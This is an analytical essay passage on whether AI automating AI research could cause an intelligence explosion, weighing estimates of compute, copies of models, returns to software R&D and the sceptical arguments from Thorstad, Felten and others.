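One advantage machines have over human researchers, even without being cleverer, is speed. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Chalmers quotes, supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once human-level machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which is singular growth in the mathematical sense. Physical limits would end this growth long before infinity, and the need to build factories would slow it sooner, because faster thinking doesn't speed up construction.

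The other advantage is that a trained model is a file that can be copied, whereas each new human expert takes about 25 years to raise and educate. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it, so when training ends, a laboratory can use the same machines to run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a laboratory able to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second.

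More recent figures allow a rough count for one company:

1. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, in December 2025. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.
2. Assume that one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips does the work of 2.5 H100s, roughly the ratio of their arithmetic speeds. OpenAI then had the equivalent of 700,000 Blackwells.
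3. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), 3.4 million Blackwells could produce about 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second from Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. That figure is for requests with a great deal of background material, which suits research. OpenAI's share would be about 100 million tokens a second.
4. Assume that the company gives 6% of its computing power to automated researchers, the share shown in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress. Experiments, training and customers get the rest. That leaves just over 6 million tokens a second.
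5. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, the company can run about 175,000 copies.

With short requests, the same chips would support about 7 million. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates tens of millions for all of OpenAI's capacity to run models, though only on a narrow set of tasks. For comparison, Forethought guesses that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of AI software research, but that very few of them work on the most capable systems.

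But the count of 175,000 copies assumes a model that can do a researcher's job, and having enough chips to run the copies doesn't make the model that capable. Forethought also warns that the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. At a thousand seconds to one, the 175,000 copies would do the work of 175 experts, or about 700 if the copies worked around the clock and the experts kept office hours. That would help a laboratory, but it would hardly amount to an intelligence explosion.

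That workforce might not stay so small. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a budget that now buys the work of 175 experts would buy the work of about 2,300 after a year, 30,000 after two years and 380,000 after three. The greatest strength of the copying argument is that its conclusion can be roughly right even if the first estimate is badly wrong. At this rate, an estimate that was a thousand times too high would delay the result by less than three years.

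Having many researchers doesn't guarantee good research, though. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the game to argue that laboratories would gain more from smarter AI researchers than from extra ones. The game is also a reason not to assume that a thousand times as many researchers would make a thousand times as much progress. Identical copies of an AI may share blind spots, and they all need computers for their experiments.

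People already do all the work of AI research, so recursive self-improvement doesn't require a machine to do anything mysterious. Defenders claim that machines can do this work too, and that once they can, a laboratory can buy more of it the way it buys electricity.

### Three feedback loops

A feedback loop by itself proves very little. The Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful plain-paper office copier, saved researchers trips to the library. Some of them worked for Xerox, so the copier presumably helped them design the next one. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a true feedback loop that stopped almost at once because each cycle added so little.

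Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops that might accelerate AI progress. In the first, AI improves AI software: the training methods, data and techniques for using a finished model. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, and eventually do everything from mining raw materials to running the factories.

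The loops differ most in how long they take. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though smaller adjustments to a finished one take much less. Putting a better chip design into production and making enough chips to matter takes many months. Building a new chip factory takes years. Forethought expects AI to automate the work in the same order, since software research happens entirely on computers and the laboratories can record their own staff doing it. Chip experts often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, which leaves less for a model to learn from.

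Each loop can go on running when the next one joins it, so there are three kinds of explosion:

| Kind of explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress speeds up | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months, to train a model | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months, to produce new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
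| Full-stack | All three | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10²³ times |

The percentages are Forethought's rough estimates of how likely progress would be to speed up if AI had already taken over all the work in question, with no regulation or war to interfere. The 90% for a full-stack explosion is therefore not the chance that one will happen. Anyone who doubts that robots will ever build a chip factory unaided has reason to put that chance far lower. The figure is high because twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, as long as raw materials hold out.

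The last column shows how much further "effective compute" could grow, meaning the amount of calculation today's methods would need to match a future system. For the software figure, Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts takes about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations to train, whereas a human learns with about 10²⁴. Closing that gap would be a gain of 100,000 times. The remaining factor of ten million is a guess about how far software could go beyond the brain, which Forethought considers very uncertain.

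A sceptic has to argue against each loop separately. The usual objection, that chips and factories would hold everything up, rules out only a software explosion if correct, because the other two kinds include making better chips or more of them. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the industrial loops start later, slowly at first. Governments would have years to watch the factories going up. The result would still be an intelligence explosion, but for a long time it would look nothing like the sudden break Vinge described.

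### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI can replace human researchers, it will more likely than not compress a century of progress into a decade. This claim sounds as wild as the singularity but assumes less. To show the scale, they ask the reader to imagine everything that people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts would walk on the moon in 1929.

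They define a century of progress as what the world would achieve in a hundred years if the number of researchers kept growing by about 4% a year, close to its average since 1930. Fitting that into ten years takes much more than ten times the effort. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so going ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much research effort. The easier discoveries also come first, so effort then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace. After ten years, the effort required is 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620 times the original.

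In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the hardware for running models was growing 2.5-fold. Epoch AI later measured a 13-fold annual fall in cost. Together, the two estimated trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year. Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, where training runs stop getting bigger, there is no software feedback loop, and the other trends slow down, AI research effort grows fivefold a year. Over a decade, that is a nearly ten-million-fold increase, and it produces more than three centuries' worth of progress.

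So MacAskill and Moorhouse would still expect a century of progress in a decade even if someone showed that recursive self-improvement in software stalls.

Their argument does require AI to do almost all the thinking that research involves. The decade they describe starts only when AI contributes as much research as all human researchers combined, which they expected within twenty years and perhaps much sooner. If machines could do only half of the work, the people doing the other half would limit the speed-up to about twofold, however many copies of the AI ran.

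They also depend on thinking being the main limit on research, which it isn't for a pharmacologist waiting on a long drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance far enough to raise the average across fields even if medicine stood still. They add that with so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing a single experiment. The first reply is less convincing, because progress in mathematics does little for a patient waiting for a drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse also concede in a note that a field can shrink as a share of the economy when its products become cheap, so its gains then count for less.

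Their footnotes contain a harder test, credited to Phil Trammell. It assumes that researchers quickly run out of work they can do in parallel and then have to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. Ten million times the research effort then raises technological growth from about 1.5% a year to about 20%. That is still thirteen times as fast, but the calculation doesn't account for discoveries getting harder to find. On these assumptions, they write, the case "no longer seems clear". An enormous supply of AI researchers could therefore produce a century of technological progress in a decade or fall well short of that, depending on how much of their research has to wait for experiments.

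### How sure the defenders are, and what they fear

Most of the careful defenders aren't sure that an intelligence explosion is coming. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He claims only a "prima facie case", one good enough to need an answer, that some abilities would then explode. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, perhaps beginning within a decade, but they grant that AI could prove only as important as the personal computer or the internet.

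AI researchers as a group were similarly divided, but they did not dismiss the idea. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked them about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer, as in two earlier rounds, was a 41–60% chance that the argument is broadly correct. Yet the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machines.

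Many who think recursive self-improvement is a serious possibility also regard it as a danger. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits and an end to the human race among the possible dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that institutions would not keep up with the pace of change, even if AI systems followed instructions. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear new weapons and a small group using AI to seize a country.

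Some people who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously want ways to slow it down. Forethought suggests that companies commit to staying below some limit, such as five times the recent pace of software progress, unless they have taken specific precautions. People who simply longed for an explosion would be unlikely to propose such a limit.

Slowing down may be difficult even for those who want to. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government probably would not try to prevent an explosion, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to achieve one first.

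## The case for fast progress without a runaway

Some sceptics accept most of Chalmers's argument but reject the proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. They agree that AI can do AI research and will speed it up, but they doubt that the gains will continue for enough rounds to put machines as far above people as people are above mice.

Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, gives the fullest statement of this position. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level of it. He therefore doesn't dispute the first premise of Good's argument, only the growth that is supposed to follow. When he published his paper in 2024, he softened his description of the growth assumptions from "implausible" to "undersupported", which is easier to defend because a claim can lack support and still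 be true. But he also writes in the published version that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial, and he needs much stronger evidence to establish that.

### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis in three parts. First, AI systems improve themselves, which raises their general intelligence. Second, this growth accelerates for a sustained period. Third, it continues until it causes a fundamental break in human history, after which machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people control what happens to humanity.

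He thinks readers underestimate how fast that growth would have to be. A thousandfold increase in machine intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or twenty years if it doubled every two years. Both are exponential growth, but most writers on the intelligence explosion have in mind something faster, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, machine intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

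Real quantities sometimes follow such a curve for a while. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that a defender has to show that growth is rapid today and also give a reason to expect it to stay rapid while intelligence increases a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

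### Ideas get harder to find

He expects a slowdown mainly because researchers make the easy discoveries first. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first catches take minutes because those fish live in shallow water and bite at anything. The remaining fish are warier and live deeper, so each one takes longer to catch.

Medicine and farming both show the pattern. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

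The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, whose work Thorstad cites, found that the research effort needed to maintain this pace rose about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Effort grew by roughly 7% a year, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before.

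Thorstad accepts that AI researchers would have one advantage over human ones. Human scientists spend more and more of their careers learning what others have already found, while a machine can store all of it. But he argues that the easier discoveries would still run out, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them. He adds that even a small loss of productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

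The supply of researchers can grow over many rounds too, and Thorstad doesn't compare the two rates. A reader commenting on *Summary*, an outline of his paper on an effective altruism forum, pointed out that progress can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last, so long as research output grows faster than the difficulty. In the case of chips, suppose that AI systems did all the research, and that doubling the power of chips let a company run twice as many of those systems. Each doubling would then add 100% to the research effort, while the next doubling would require only 14% more. These assumptions are generous, since copies of one system may get in each other's way and factories take years to build. But the example shows that the eighteen-fold figure is not by itself an argument against an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that ideas get harder to find and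 still projected a century of progress in a decade.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

If one tenth of a process can't go any faster, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast. Thorstad takes this arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and uses it to argue that a single component that is hard to improve could limit the speed of self-improvement as a whole. Computer scientists have worked on search methods and neural networks for decades and may be close to the best possible performance on some of them. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he doesn't expect anyone to make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

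The same arithmetic also shows that progress can be fast despite a bottleneck. If AI research as a whole went ten times as fast as it does now, a decade's progress at today's pace would take a year. Bostrom's 18-month model would be wrong, but the world would still have very little time to adjust.

A recent version of the bottleneck argument concerns experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated scientists who choose hypotheses and test them. A more intelligent scientist picks useful hypotheses more often, but each test takes the same time no matter who runs it. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, a scientist who always knows the best choice finds useful results only about five times as fast as one who knows it a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses, because some of the guesses succeed. The advantage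 grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed ten times. When tests took a hundred times as long, even the scientist who always knew the best choice took nearly a hundred times as long to finish.

Luuk works for the drug company Pfizer, and this problem is familiar in his industry. But the cap on the advantage follows from how he defines intelligence. His simulated scientists choose hypotheses from a list, so they can't think of new ones or invent quicker tests, which is a large part of what clever scientists do. He also grants that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. Much of AI research is digital, although a new leading model still takes months to train.

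Thorstad's argument from physical limits has a similar weakness. He explains that most experts expected Moore's law to end because packing more transistors into the same space produces more heat than a circuit can safely withstand, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He infers that any way of improving AI will eventually run into limits like these. Hardly anyone disputes that, but the question is how far away the limits are. Forethought guessed that AI software alone could improve by a factor of a trillion before reaching them. That guess may be much too high, but the limits on shrinking transistors don't determine how much training methods could improve.

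### From computing power to intelligence

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities underlying it, such as processing speed and memory. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, while performance improved roughly linearly. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad doubts that defenders of the singularity hypothesis can say what that would mean.

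Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, had worked out the chess example in 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He first warned about the word "exponential". A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but it doesn't produce a wealth explosion. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, but that ten-billion-fold improvement did not make people ten billion times happier or healthier.

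Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of their games. For more than thirty years, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line while both computers and algorithms improved exponentially. Growth of 60% a year multiplies computing power by about 1.3 million over thirty years. If the programs gained 40 points a year (a round number, for illustration), their ratings would rise by 1,200 points in the same period.

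Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that each doubling of a machine's intelligence added only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. In his formula, the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine a thousand times as intelligent as the starting point would improve only three times as fast as one that was ten times as intelligent. Under Chalmers's thesis, it would improve a hundred times as fast. Felten's machines would keep improving forever, but their intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. He found this model very plausible, though he didn't claim to know that machine design works this way, and he thought it was enough to refute Good's word "unquestionably".

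But the straight line in this example depends on the choice of unit. A 64% chance of winning means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A program that gains 1,200 points has odds of about 1,000 to 1 of beating its earlier self. Measured by the odds, the programs' strength in the same games doubled every three years, which is exponential growth.

Some of Felten's argument still holds when ability is measured in odds instead of rating points. Computing power grew by a factor of 1.3 million and the odds by a factor of a thousand, so returns diminished on either scale. If the odds replace the points in his formula, machine intelligence grows roughly with the square of time, which is much faster than a straight line but still not an explosion. But there is no particular reason to think either unit measures the ability to design AI, and no chess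 result can show which is closer. Straight-line growth can also matter a great deal, since chess programs improved that way until they passed the human world champion, and then kept improving.

### What is wrong with the defences

Thorstad complains that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example, comparing Turing with an average person. The example comes from the first years of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Also, Turing's advantage was in designing machines, and some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at design. Chalmers could avoid the second problem by talking about design ability throughout, but then he would need Turing's computers to have had some design ability of their own and the gap between Turing and an average person to count as small.

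These objections succeed against the example. They leave the thesis without evidence, though, which is different from giving evidence against it.

Bostrom's defence is more detailed. He divides the effort that goes into improving AI, which he calls optimisation power, by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

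Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Engineers who had simulated one human brain could quickly simplify the simulation or copy other brains. They could give a system more to read, perhaps the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds all of this believable but says none of it leads to superintelligence. Humanity, for example, already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that AI might take off once its general reasoning became good enough to work on itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions only restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

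Bostrom and Thorstad's most important disagreement is about history. If a machine twice as intelligent puts twice the effort into improving itself, and recalcitrance (the difficulty of making improvements) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent improves four times as fast. He justifies this by claiming that Moore's law and progress in software doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort grew eighteen-fold, and that doubling the transistors doesn't double the intelligence.

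The first of those answers weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, whereas the eighteen-fold figure is the rise in effort needed for one more doubling. At one doubling every two years, chips in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as in 1971, so a doubling took eighteen times the effort but added three million times as many transistors. If transistors were a measure of intelligence, recalcitrance would have fallen enormously, much as Bostrom assumed. If each doubling instead raised intelligence by an equal step, as on a chess rating scale, recalcitrance rose eighteen-fold and Thorstad is right. His case against Bostrom therefore depends on his second answer, which requires a suitable unit of intelligence, and neither philosopher has found one.

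### How much growth is enough to be dangerous

Thorstad's definition is strict, and readers of *Summary* asked whether it was too strict. One didn't see why an intelligence explosion had to last more than a few days. The answer was that if growth accelerates but soon stops, the result is something like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent beings and no longer control their own fate. If so, it makes little difference if growth levels off soon afterwards.

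If AI research went ten times as fast as now for two years and then returned to its old pace, it would not be a singularity under Thorstad's definition. But governments would have had only two years to deal with twenty years' worth of AI progress.

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini took this middle position in *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk at AIH Lab's 2024 Hong Kong workshop *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs*. He accepted that philosophers' recent criticisms make the most extreme scenarios highly improbable. But he argued that self-improvement could still, within a short time, change what AI systems can do by enough to matter for safety, and that people who work on AI safety should take this seriously.

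Kirk-Giannini (2025) later moved closer to the defenders. Announcing a new paper in July, he said that there were more good arguments for the singularity hypothesis, and fewer good ones against it, than many philosophers assume. In *Rebooting the singularity*, he and Tom Davidson of Forethought separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on the growth of machine learning and a new mathematical model.

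One reader of the paper objected to treating copies of an AI system as extra researchers. He wrote that OpenAI's own results show a model needs exponentially more computing power for equal gains in accuracy, and that identical copies bring no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini asked him to imagine a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that could duplicate her. A laboratory hires from a limited pool, he argued, so later hires are usually less able than the first, but each copy of Ava would be as good as Ava and could learn new things. The reader agreed about the first few copies, but said that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that copying helps a great deal at first and less later on. That would be enough for the weak version but might not be for the strong one.

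Thorstad welcomes arguments about AI risk that don't depend on a singularity, but he thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how a single system could take over the world. If AI is less powerful, proponents have to explain how such systems could destroy humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do it. If the danger is far off, it may be better to leave the problem to later generations, who will know more about the machines. It is fair to ask this of anyone who predicts extinction, but these objections have less force against someone who expects a few years of very fast progress and worries about war or the seizure of a government.

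### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams gives a useful description of where such sceptics stand. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed it up; this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task; and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each prediction combines a claim about the direction of AI progress with a claim about its speed and extent.

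Williams considers himself a "responsible" sceptic, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He suspects that self-improvement will be slower than its believers expect, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the transformation of the world more gradual. But responsible sceptics don't call today's systems fancy autocomplete, claim that progress is about to stop, or suppose that human abilities have some mysterious basis that no machine could copy. In the week Williams wrote, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams thought the proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

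He makes two admissions that sceptics often leave out. First, none of the reasons for doubt he knows of is decisive, so the believers may be right, and he wants governments and the public to give that possibility considerable weight. Second, the best sceptical arguments do not dispute the direction of AI progress, and a world in which AI gradually takes over most intellectual work would still be very strange.

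Someone who tells the owner of Felten's savings account that he will be rich is right about the direction, but being right about the direction can matter a lot or very little. Whether the people who predict superintelligence are also right about the direction depends on which kind of slowdown the sceptic expects. If AI improves slowly but steadily, it will still pass the human level in every field, and the believers will have been wrong only about the date. If progress levels off, as population growth did, AI may never reach that level. Thorstad's arguments from bottlenecks and physical limits point towards levelling off. Felten's formula describes the first case, since his machines never stop improving.

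### What the sceptics concede

These sceptics concede that nothing about the mechanism of an intelligence explosion is magical. Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines will approach human intelligence, and he allows that early research in a field often gets easier before it gets harder, so a self-improvement loop could run quickly for some time. Williams goes further and accepts most of the predicted changes, but expects them to take longer. Anyone who holds this position can no longer argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible or meaningless, and has to argue instead about how fast it would proceed.

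Those who expect fast progress without a runaway agree with critics who call the belief a faith that its most confident forms go well beyond the evidence. Thorstad's complaint that Bostrom sometimes just restates his hope is close to Bringsjord's charge of fideism, and both Thorstad and Williams start by giving the claim a low probability because it is so extraordinary. But they don't argue from the belief's resemblance to religion or from the AI companies' finances. Their objections concern measurable quantities, such as how much research each improvement takes and how much faster AI makes that research, and they would have to change their minds if the measurements came out the other way.

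## When does a self-improvement loop run away?

Thorstad and his opponents disagree about the relative size of two effects: better AI speeds up research, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A short equation shows how much depends on which effect is larger. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, and suppose that the speed at which it grows depends on how large it already is:

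dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is the speed of growth, or how much A gains per year. On the right, k sets the overall pace and A^p is A raised to the power p. The exponent determines how the speed changes when A doubles. If p is 1, the speed doubles too. If p is 0.8, it rises by a factor of only 1.74, and if p is 1.3, by a factor of 2.46.

Imagine three AI industries that differ only in p. Each starts at A = 1 with k = 0.5 a year, so at first they all grow equally fast. For any p other than 1, calculus gives

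A^(1 − p) = 1 + (1 − p) × k × t

where t is the number of years since the start. With p = 0.8, this works out to A = (1 + 0.1t)^5, which reaches 32 after ten years. When p is exactly 1, A follows the ordinary exponential curve e^(0.5t) and reaches about 148. With p = 1.3, the formula becomes 1 ÷ A^0.3 = 1 − 0.15t. The right side falls to zero after about 6.7 years, and the left side can only be zero if A is infinite.

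| Years | A if p = 0.8 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 20 | 2,150 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite since year 6.7 |

With p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. With p = 1, every doubling takes 1.4 years. With p = 1.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into 6.7 years. After two years, the industries are still so close together that someone measuring them roughly could easily mistake one for another. After six years, the one with p = 1.3 is a hundred times ahead of the one with p = 1.

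Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works with such models expects capability to become infinite. These modelers claim only that the curve might fit better than an exponential over a large range of capability, until some factor missing from the equation becomes important. Biologists model the growth of a young bacterial colony as exponential with the same kind of limit in mind.

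### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody can look up p, but economists have a model that breaks it into parts. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain how research produces new technology, and Ord shows how recent work adapts it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it accounts for researchers duplicating work or spending time on coordination. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that going ten times as fast takes 21.5 times the effort, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.75.

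The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time technology becomes four times as good, a fixed-size team's yearly percentage improvement falls by half. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero slows percentage growth. In Jones's model, technology keeps growing exponentially only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps growing.

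AI changes the model because the researchers are now part of the technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research. A laboratory that halves the computation each AI researcher needs can run twice as many of them on the same chips. So the number of researchers L equals the laboratory's compute C multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

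If compute stays fixed, this is the equation from the beginning of the section, with δ × C^λ as k and

p = 1 + λ − β

The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently, when λ ÷ β is above 1. For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.45, then p is 1.3 and the model runs away. If β is 0.95 instead, p is 0.8 and it doesn't. Ideas get harder to find in both cases.

The A in this model measures efficiency, so the amount of AI labour explodes, but the individual AI workers don't get any cleverer. Ord therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive. For the same reason, the model doesn't describe the intelligence explosion Good had in mind, in which each machine is cleverer than the last.

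### How large is r?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, call the ratio λ ÷ β "returns to software R&D", or r. They define it as the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. Software can double through gains in efficiency or ability. They count a gain in ability as a doubling if it adds as much intellectual output as running twice as many copies would.

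They explain r with an imaginary laboratory that has a fixed stock of chips. It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months, so progress fizzles. But if those doublings take only three papers and four and a half, they need a month and a half and then a little over a month. If that pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

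Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed for a given level of accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort and arrived at an r of 1.4. Other kinds of software gave quite different answers:

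| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | About 4 |

The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing 28%, the yearly improvement in the typical algorithm for large problems, by about 7%, the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. For language models, which matter most here, Forethought had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch AI. That analysis suggested an r at least as high as for image recognition.

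These estimates are too imprecise to show whether a loop would run away. Epoch AI's range for image recognition, 0.8 to 2.4, is consistent with both a loop that dies out and one that runs away. Counting researchers ignores changes in their average ability. The study also measured the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of automated researchers a laboratory can run depends on the computing power each one uses after training.

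Forethought then raises the estimate of r twice. Techniques applied after training, such as better prompts and tools, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. Improvements in ability that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Forethought's best guess is then between 1 and 4. Raising the estimate is reasonable both times, but the size of each increase is a judgement, and without the increases the bottom of the range would fall below 1.

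In the chip industry, the research effort behind Moore's law rose about 14% for each doubling, which works out to an r of a little over 5. Forethought reports an r of about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware in general. Moore's law is one of the best-known examples of diminishing returns, yet its r was far above 1. Progress in chips still didn't run away, because people did the research.

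Software could still improve very quickly for a year with an r below 1. Suppose that software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. With an r of 3, the doublings take 30 days, then 19, 12 and 7.6, and the modelled level of software becomes infinite after 81 days. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches the physical limit for a fixed stock of chips, where r would be zero.

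### When chips hold researchers back

All the estimates of r come from decades when computers were improving quickly. Researchers had more chips to experiment on every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower than estimated in a laboratory whose AI workforce doubled while its compute stayed the same.

How much lower depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and if it is below 1, it can't. Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important in a laboratory, and the number of researchers grows a million-fold with no added chips. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 2 raises the laboratory's research output about 250,000-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output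 almost doubles, and no number of extra researchers could push it past double.

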